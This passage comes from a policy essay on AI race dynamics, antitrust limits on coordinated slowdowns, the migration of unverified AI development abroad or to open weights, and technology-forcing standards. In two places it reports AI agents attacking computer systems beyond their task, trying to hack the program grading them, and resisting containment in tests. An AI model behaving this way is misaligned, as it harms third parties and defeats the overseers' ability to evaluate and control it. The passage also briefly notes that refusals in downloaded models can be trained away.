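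Some later models divide the race into many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that act safely give up some of their payoff in each round and develop more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others find out that a team is unsafe, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from the market.

A small example shows how much detection can matter. Suppose two teams share a market worth $100 million per round in proportion to their speed, precautions cost $10 million, and an unsafe team works twice as fast. Against a safe rival, a safe team earns $50 million less its costs, or $40 million. An unsafe team takes two-thirds of the market, about $67 million, if nobody finds out. If the chance of being found out is above 40%, its average earnings fall below $40 million and it would do better to be safe. (This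 leaves out the prize for finishing first, which could make the gamble worthwhile again.)

The payoffs in a race therefore depend partly on institutions, such as inspectors and courts. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield built on this idea in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each firm believes it should defect. They argued that firms can escape the problem by changing the conditions that cause it. Cooperation gets easier if firms trust each other more, gain more when all cooperate, lose less by cooperating when others don't, gain less by defecting, or suffer more if everyone defects.

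A guarantee requirement would make some of those conditions worse. Because a full guarantee reduces capability so much, a firm would lose a lot by cooperating alone and gain a lot by cheating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's argument therefore gives more hope for a shared duty to run tests than for a voluntary agreement to sell only verified systems.

### The case for deregulating to win

Many politicians draw the opposite lesson from the idea of a race. They argue that if a rival country will develop powerful AI whatever happens, safety rules at home only make it more likely that the rival develops it first. A government that believes this will want as few rules as possible until it has won, after which it could impose safety standards on everyone.

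*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and documents how widely it has spread. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws might weaken the economy and national security. Abiri finds a narrower version in China, where in 2023 the authorities dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content rules.

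*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the description of the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. They think people overestimate what a country gains by racing and overlook that its decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. If so, mutual restraint may be possible, and racing would not be in either country's interest.

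Abiri accepts the aim of national security and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. He identifies three assumptions that all have to be true:

- A temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- The security that comes from being first outweighs the dangers of getting there without safeguards.

Abiri's evidence is strongest against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.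 Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

The MMLU figure probably exaggerates how close the countries were, because by the end of 2024 the leading models were scoring near the top of the scale, where the test can hardly distinguish them. Still, the overall pattern supports Abiri's view that a country that gives up safety for speed is likely to gain months rather than decades.

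Short leads also make a guarantee requirement harder to defend. If a rival is only months behind, a rule that delays domestic developers by two years gives the rival the lead. The regulated country might then catch up quickly, for the same reasons its rival did, but it would be behind in the meantime.

Abiri's second argument helps them less. He says that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. His rules include disclosure, licensing and compulsory red-teaming, and a company can comply with most of these while keeping the same product. Evidence that developers can afford to publish a safety report does not show that they can afford to replace a general chatbot with a narrower verified system.

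Abiri's third point, that a country's own AI systems can harm it even if it wins the race, is a much stronger reply to the deregulators. He lists cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Armstrong and colleagues make the same assumption when they give every team, including the winner, zero points for a disaster. A government that deregulates to win has to believe that the winner's system will probably be safe enough to be worth having.

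Abiri therefore makes a good case against abandoning safety rules for the sake of a lead. But a rule that makes one country's systems much less capable needs further support, such as evidence that rivals would follow it or that domestic systems are dangerous enough to justify falling behind.

### What the companies said in 2026

In 2026, AI companies openly described the pressure that the models predict. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported in its February newsletter that Anthropic had changed its safety policy and would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leading team's precautions in the race model depend on its lead.

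In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a slowdown on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them.

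Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step requires a company to give up some privacy but little capability. The steps that would slow a company down depend on others joining in, as we would expect from the models. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That is also a reason to be cautious about such proposals, since a leading company may favor an agreement that preserves its position.

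The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord therefore left the companies free to keep racing.

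In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also argued that one careful company can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

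This "race to the top" is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It would be much weaker if the responsible practice meant selling a product that was two years out of date. A few recruits might admire the decision, but most customers would choose a competitor.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that even Amodei's plan relies too much on domestic action. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

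### When rivals agree to hold back

Antitrust law is an obstacle for American companies that want to agree not to race. It exists to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint promise to delay better models looks very much like that kind of agreement.

Six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani reports that the subscribers do not object to a company independently deciding to slow down. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

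Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

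Which of them is right depends on what the companies do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that American courts treat agreements between competitors in two main ways. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

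Felstead applies this to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would pause work when a model showed dangerous capabilities. The legal risk varies with the form of the pause:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides independently to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court may see an illegal restriction of output |
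| Each company contracts with the same auditor, whose findings about one can make the others pause | Uncertain, though objective tests would help the companies' case |
| A law requires the pause | None |

The last row is a strong reason to prefer a legal guarantee requirement to a voluntary one. Customers could sue the frontier developers under antitrust law for agreeing among themselves to sell nothing without a certificate, but obeying the same condition would not break that law if Congress imposed it.

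Developers could probably still share the work of preparing for a law that requires safety guarantees. Felstead thinks courts would uphold most joint safety research, and a 1993 law directs them to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that register a venture can also limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount. Developers could plausibly use this law to write specifications and build verifiers together, and split the large one-off cost. But the same law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it may not protect a joint promise to hold a model back.

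Felstead suggests that Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a defined danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law. Regulators could also issue new guidelines to replace the general ones they withdrew in December 2024. Guidelines would be quicker, but they would not stop private lawsuits like the September case, which subscribers brought. A waiver that covered only conversations would leave doubt about any resulting agreement.

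### Certificates between rivals who distrust each other

An agreement between countries would avoid the antitrust problem if each government turned it into law, but each side would still have a reason to cheat. Suppose two bitter rivals in the race model, with m = 1, agree on complete safety. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one secretly reduces its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 66% and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The honest side's expected payoff drops to 0.34, and there is now a 12% chance of disaster. Either side might cheat for the gain or because it suspected the other of cheating.

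Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think certificates could solve much of this problem. The two governments would first agree on a world model, a specification and a proof checker. Before running a powerful system, a developer would send a certificate to the other government, which would run the checker on its own computers, so nobody would have to believe the developer's account of its testing. The other government could also use signed fingerprints from security chips to confirm that the program in use was the one in the certificate.

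Other ways of verifying an agreement require more trust. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making slowdown commitments verifiable, and he compares them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. That could work well among American companies. China seems less likely to admit American evaluators to its leading laboratories, or the United States to admit Chinese ones, because the evaluators could learn a great deal unrelated to safety. A proof checker with a few hundred lines of code is small enough for experts on both sides to read for themselves.

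A certificate can also keep commercial and military secrets safer. A proof about a gatekeeper holds whatever system sits behind it, so the developer need not reveal how that system works or how capable it is. Test results would reveal much more. Being able to show that a system is safe without showing how capable it is is an advantage if Armstrong and colleagues are right that races usually become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities.

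Even with certificates, the rivals would still have to agree on what to certify. Two governments might accept the same proof checker and still argue for years about the specification, especially if one version favoured one country's companies. The agreement could also cover only the dangers that someone can specify.

The hardest cheating to catch would be a system that its developer never declared. The other side can reject a bad certificate or ask for a missing one only if it knows the system exists. It would have to find undeclared systems by other means, such as tracking advanced chips or watching for data centres large enough to train a frontier model.

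## Where unverified models would go

A developer may be able to escape a guarantee requirement without hiding a system from inspectors. It could train its next model in a country without the rule, publish the model for anyone to download, or keep it for private use. Companies too small for the rule to cover could also do the work instead. Migration is the movement of unverified development or use to places, actors or forms that a rule does not cover. How much it weakens a guarantee requirement depends on how much activity would move and how dangerous that activity would be after moving.

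### Another country

A frontier developer could probably move its legal headquarters within months, and some of its engineers would follow. Its computing power is much harder to move. Every site that Epoch AI lists as holding the record for AI computing capacity since August 2024 is in the United States, and the record has doubled about every seven months.

China is the most obvious alternative, since it has abundant energy, its own chip industry and strong developers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw,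 and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity, and Horinger will probably remain far behind it until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI's list, a Google site in Nebraska already had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so one of China's best sites roughly matches the American record from 27 months earlier.

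The shortage extends well beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Other countries can't rely on Huawei as a substitute either, because it has shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad while Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

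A developer could instead use American chips in a third country, as Chinese companies have done on a large scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that foreign data centres give China remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The same estimate is that this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

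That forecast came out in October, before the US government acted against the practice. The US export-control bureau says its new rule aims to stop companies getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, using advanced chips in a data centre has required a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also requires a licence.

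But the licence requirement for those five countries does not apply to qualifying users with an American headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. The rule would therefore hinder a developer that gave up its American headquarters but would do little to stop an American company from training an unverified model in Malaysia. To prevent that, a guarantee requirement would have to bind the company wherever it worked.

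Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier in finished models than in hardware. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best Chinese open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available American model had reached 93 days earlier. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October.

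The gap may now widen, because Chinese developers relied heavily on American technology. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China. Researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, estimated in October that the American lead could grow to nine months, from three to six, if they could no longer train on the outputs of American models.

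A guarantee requirement could erase the current American lead. A gatekeeper that rejects half of a system's answers would cause a lag of about 110 days, according to the earlier estimate. That would put the best American model on the market slightly behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers might then switch to a developer that takes fewer precautions. According to Axios, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai published no safety framework.

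It is less clear that the rule would cause anyone to build more dangerous systems. Chinese developers are already short of chips and would presumably use every chip they could get with or without the rule. If an American company slowed down, their models would gain customers and revenue, which could pay for better models later, but the models would not immediately become more capable.

### What rules would cost the American lead

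In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety regulation would reduce America's advantage. He started from an American lead of ten to one in computing power, which he thought was worth one to two years, and then estimated the effect of the kind of disclosure and testing that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require.

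1. Two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself.
2. He expected the training of GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1%.
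4. He added perhaps another 1% for the next demands he expected, which were outside audits and chips that report their location.

A lead of 10 to 1 would then shrink to about 9.8 to 1. Alexander compared this with selling advanced chips to China, which by the calculations he cites would reduce America's advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

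Alexander's method can be extended to safety guarantees, though he did not apply it to them. If a rule multiplies the computing that American developers need by k, it divides their lead by k.

| Rule | k | American lead, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, testing and audits, by Alexander's estimate | 1.02 | 9.8 |
| The same, if the true cost is ten times as high | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Checked outputs, half of which pass | 2 | 5 |
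| Weight-sparse networks | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.01 |

His argument is therefore a good defence of rules that place little burden on developers. But it counts against a requirement that only weight-sparse networks could satisfy, because the requirement would leave American developers with the equivalent of a tenth or a hundredth of China's computing power.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the direct cost of compliance is the wrong thing to measure. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the essay argues that it slows the business by far more than that. Compliance work might also put off talented recruits, and rules tend to accumulate. The essay also questions whether China will be content to follow, since its government has often redirected huge sums to whatever it considers strategic.

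Alexander partly allowed for friction, because his 1% is ten times the direct cost of testing. If his figure was still too low by a factor of ten, the delay would be about 29 days when the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year. The United States would stay ahead, but it would lose almost a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. That lead is also much shorter than the one to two years Alexander expected from a tenfold advantage in computing, so the United States has less time to spare than his ratio suggests.

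Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought his second 1% was far too low. One argued that chips that report their location would require a redesign of how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that a cap on the computing used in training, which some safety advocates want, holds companies back more every year as they install more chips. A reader also cited Europe, which promised that its AI Act would help it compete and still has a weak AI industry. The Act is unlikely to be the main cause, since its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when European developers were already well behind. Investors may have been wary of it earlier, though.

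### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Raschka measures such a model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had an equal or better score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in November. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

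Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. All of these figures compare published models with products on sale. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

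Customers already use open-weight models as a substitute for closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They report that Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. OpenAI's volume has probably grown since then, but demand for open-weight models is clearly large.

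A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it for others to download. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 in June because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because copies on other people's computers work without contacting the company. Moonshot also can't see what those copies are doing, correct a fault in them or cut off a dangerous user. Anyone with a copy of a model can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests with a fairly small amount of extra training.

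When a guarantee depends on a gatekeeper, the proof covers the model and the gatekeeper together, but someone who downloads the model can run it without the gatekeeper. A proof about the network itself would still hold after the download, but it would no longer apply once the new owner changed the parameters. A guarantee requirement would therefore make it illegal to publish nearly all powerful general models, unless it exempted them.

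Hardware is only a modest obstacle to using a published model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single server with eight of them, which is a common configuration. Few people own such a server, but many companies rent them out by the hour.

If only the United States prohibited publishing open-weight models, the best model available for download would not change, because it is Chinese. The prohibition would matter more if an American developer took the lead in open-weight models, or if Chinese developers depended on published American work. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

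### Use inside the company

A rule that applies only to release would leave companies free to use unverified models themselves, and they have strong reasons to do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software. A developer can benefit from a model it never sells, especially if the model helps to build the next one.

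Companies are already keeping powerful models for internal use, even without a guarantee requirement. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which it used heavily for coding, other work by AI agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no plans to release the system. By November, private models were far more powerful than anything on sale, according to more than two dozen sources in Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

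Keeping a model inside a company protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it offers much less protection from the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article's sources said the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

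Internal use is the easiest route for lawmakers to reach, since the company, its staff and its computers stay where they are. The rule has to cover training and use as well as release, and inspectors need some way to learn which models a company is running. A rule that covered only release could make matters worse by encouraging developers to use their most capable systems internally, where outsiders know least about them.

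A company could also comply while using a powerful model internally if it kept the model on isolated computers and sold only outputs, such as computer programs with proofs, that had passed a verified gatekeeper. Guaranteeing the isolation would be the hard part, because employees would be tempted to give the model wider access to get more work out of it.

### Smaller developers and copied abilities

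A rule for frontier developers needs a threshold, and a company can avoid the rule by staying below it. Many proposals set the threshold by the computing used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes less suitable every year. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁶ in a little over two years, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover a new model with the same abilities.

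Smaller developers could also find the hardware. Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. But it is spread among many owners, and a company would have to gather enough of it in one place, or train across several sites, to approach the frontier.

In distillation, a developer sends a large model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model can acquire much of the large one's skill at those tasks for a fraction of the original cost, without the large model's gatekeeper. American companies have tried harder to prevent distillation since September. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

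A guarantee requirement might reduce distillation. If a developer could not sell access to an unverified model, competitors could not train their own models on its answers. They could still copy a verified system, but only from answers that had passed the gatekeeper. The DeepSeek researchers expected to fall three to six months further behind without outputs from American models to learn from, which suggests that the effect could be substantial. Slower progress at the American frontier would then slow some developers the rule did not cover.

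### Evidence from carbon and pollution

Economists have studied the same worry about environmental rules for decades. If one country puts a price on carbon emissions, its steelworks may lose business to foreign competitors. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a carbon price cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 14, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes.

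That is also the average Branger and Quirion (2014) found across 25 modelling studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* Most estimates were between 5% and 25%. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) is an outlier. Leakage reached 130% in one of its scenarios, so the policy increased global emissions. Babiker's model gave energy-intensive industries economies of scale and let buyers switch freely between domestic and foreign products.

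Studies of actual policies have generally found little carbon leakage. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of it from Europe's carbon market, but permits in that market were cheap for years, and exposed industries got many of them free. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), however, found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

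The related pollution haven effect is the movement of dirty industry towards places with weaker rules. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) found that stricter American air-quality rules led the multinationals they affected to increase foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) helps explain why the average effect is often small. The industries with the highest pollution costs, such as cement, tend to be the hardest to move.

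A simple formula shows what such figures would mean for AI. Suppose a rule removes an amount of risk D at home, a share q of the activity moves abroad, and the activity is r times as dangerous there. If the risks simply add up, the world's risk falls by:

D(1 − qr)

With a leakage of 14%, the rule would do more harm than good only if AI development were more than seven times as dangerous where it moved. If half the activity moved, it would need to be only twice as dangerous there to cancel the benefit.

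Leakage could be much higher for AI than for carbon. A steel company takes years to build a new plant, while a customer can change AI suppliers almost immediately. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute over safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Frontier AI also has the economies of scale that produced Babiker's high figure, since a model costs billions to train and little to copy. Under a carbon price, a factory can mostly keep making the same steel at a higher cost, whereas a guarantee requirement could leave a developer with a different and weaker product.

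Leakage may be easier to limit in AI than in carbon, because AI needs chips that only a few companies can make, and governments already restrict where those chips go. In the carbon models, much of the leakage comes through fuel prices. When one region uses less coal and oil, they become cheaper, and other regions burn more. If regulated developers bought fewer chips, chips could also become cheaper for everyone else, but export controls could keep many of them from the most worrying buyers. Distillation would also reduce leakage for as long as unregulated developers learned from regulated ones.

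Neither set of arguments establishes a leakage rate. The carbon evidence shows that a one-sided rule does not automatically fail, but the estimates come from industries where compliance costs far less than it would for the developer of a general chatbot. A leakage rate well above 25% is plausible if customers can freely buy unverified models from abroad.

### Rules for anyone who sells into a market

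A market-access rule binds every seller in a territory, wherever it makes its product. A Chinese toy company has to meet European safety standards to sell toys in Europe, so a European competitor can't avoid those standards for the toys it sells there by moving its factory to China. A guarantee requirement could work the same way, and would then protect domestic developers from competition with unverified models at home, but not in other markets.

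Such rules sometimes spread further. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence on standards elsewhere. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy the rules. Bradford expects the effect when the market is large, the regulator is capable and strict, customers cannot easily leave, and companies find it impractical to split their products by region. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread both through companies and through other governments.

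The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and their published safety frameworks apply to their models wherever they are sold. South Korea has passed an AI law that, like the EU's, places extra duties on systems with a large effect on people's lives. But Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld its image-processing models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, but released them elsewhere. An AI company can sell different products in different regions much more easily than a chemicals manufacturer can.

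The cost of a rule affects how far it spreads. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in a territory that requires guarantees, and its verified version would earn 30% less than its ordinary one. If it sold only the verified version, it would lose $9 billion a year outside the territory. If keeping two versions costs $1 billion, it will keep two. If the territory instead required $50 million of tests, the company could run them once and sell the same model everywhere. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow one market's rules worldwide, is therefore more likely to spread testing and disclosure than guarantees.

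Restricting market access also gives little protection from the worst harms. A European rule could keep an unverified chatbot off the European market, but it couldn't stop someone elsewhere from using the chatbot to make a pathogen, or stop the pathogen from reaching Europe.

### Closing the routes

Governments could combine a guarantee requirement with measures against migration, though each measure covers only some of the routes.

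| Measure | What it could limit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Frontier development in other countries | Cooperation among the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and control of rented chips |
| Licences for large training runs | Unverified models inside companies, and large runs by little-known developers | A register of large computing clusters, inspectors with access, and a threshold that falls over time |
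| Border rules | Sales from abroad | Help from cloud providers, app stores and payment companies |
| International agreement | All new development in the countries that join | American and Chinese membership, inspection, and a penalty for staying out |

Chip controls are the furthest developed of these, but their effect may weaken. Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Smuggling alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Governments could therefore use chip controls to support a guarantee requirement for a few years.

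Chip export controls now depend mainly on who will use the chips and where. Governments could also require every large foreign buyer to provide the same safety guarantees as domestic developers. That would extend the rule to other countries without waiting for them to pass laws, but it would also give those countries a strong reason to support an alternative supplier.

Enforcing licences for training runs requires finding the runs. Cottier and Bye's work suggests that the biggest data centres are hard to hide, because their cooling equipment is visible from space. But the upper end of their estimate for Horinger was almost four times the lower end, and a photograph of a cooling tower does not show what the computers are training. To find that out, an inspector would need records from the chips or access to the building. The licensing threshold would also have to fall by about two-thirds each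 year to keep up with better methods, and the lower threshold would gradually bring universities and small companies under the rule.

Border rules have a partial precedent in carbon policy. The EU now charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them. In the studies that Branger and Quirion combined, such charges reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of steel, but an AI system's answers arrive over the internet, among billions of other messages. Large cloud providers and app stores could refuse to carry unverified models, which would stop most ordinary customers from using them. Stopping imports of goods that an unverified model had helped to design would be much harder.

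An international agreement could cover more routes than any other measure, and it could start without every country. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and every country eventually did. An AI agreement could deny advanced chips to countries that refused to sign. This threat would put pressure on most countries, but less on China as its own chip production grows, so China would probably have to be a founding member.

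Even a universal agreement would come too late to stop people from using models that developers had already published. Existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work after the agreement took effect, and their owners could keep improving them with ordinary hardware.

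## Setting a standard before anyone can meet it

Nobody can yet supply a safety guarantee for a general chatbot, but that alone does not rule out a law that requires one. Legislatures have sometimes required things that no company could do at the time, and companies have then learned to do them. A law of this kind, called a technology-forcing standard, sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet and a deadline meant to get companies to develop technology that can.

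Such a law usually has four parts. A target sets the result that products must achieve, and a deadline gives companies time to work out how. A waiver lets the regulator postpone the deadline if honest efforts fail. A penalty makes it more expensive to ignore the law than to obey it.

The regulator also has to judge what is achievable. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that this means knowing both the technology and the industry's capacity to innovate. If the target is too easy, companies will install what they already have. If it is too hard, they may spend heavily on something that never works. The companies know the most about what they could achieve, but they have a reason to call the target impossible.

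### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

By the late 1950s, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which makes exhaust gases less harmful by passing them over a chemical catalyst. Carmakers did not install it. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement.

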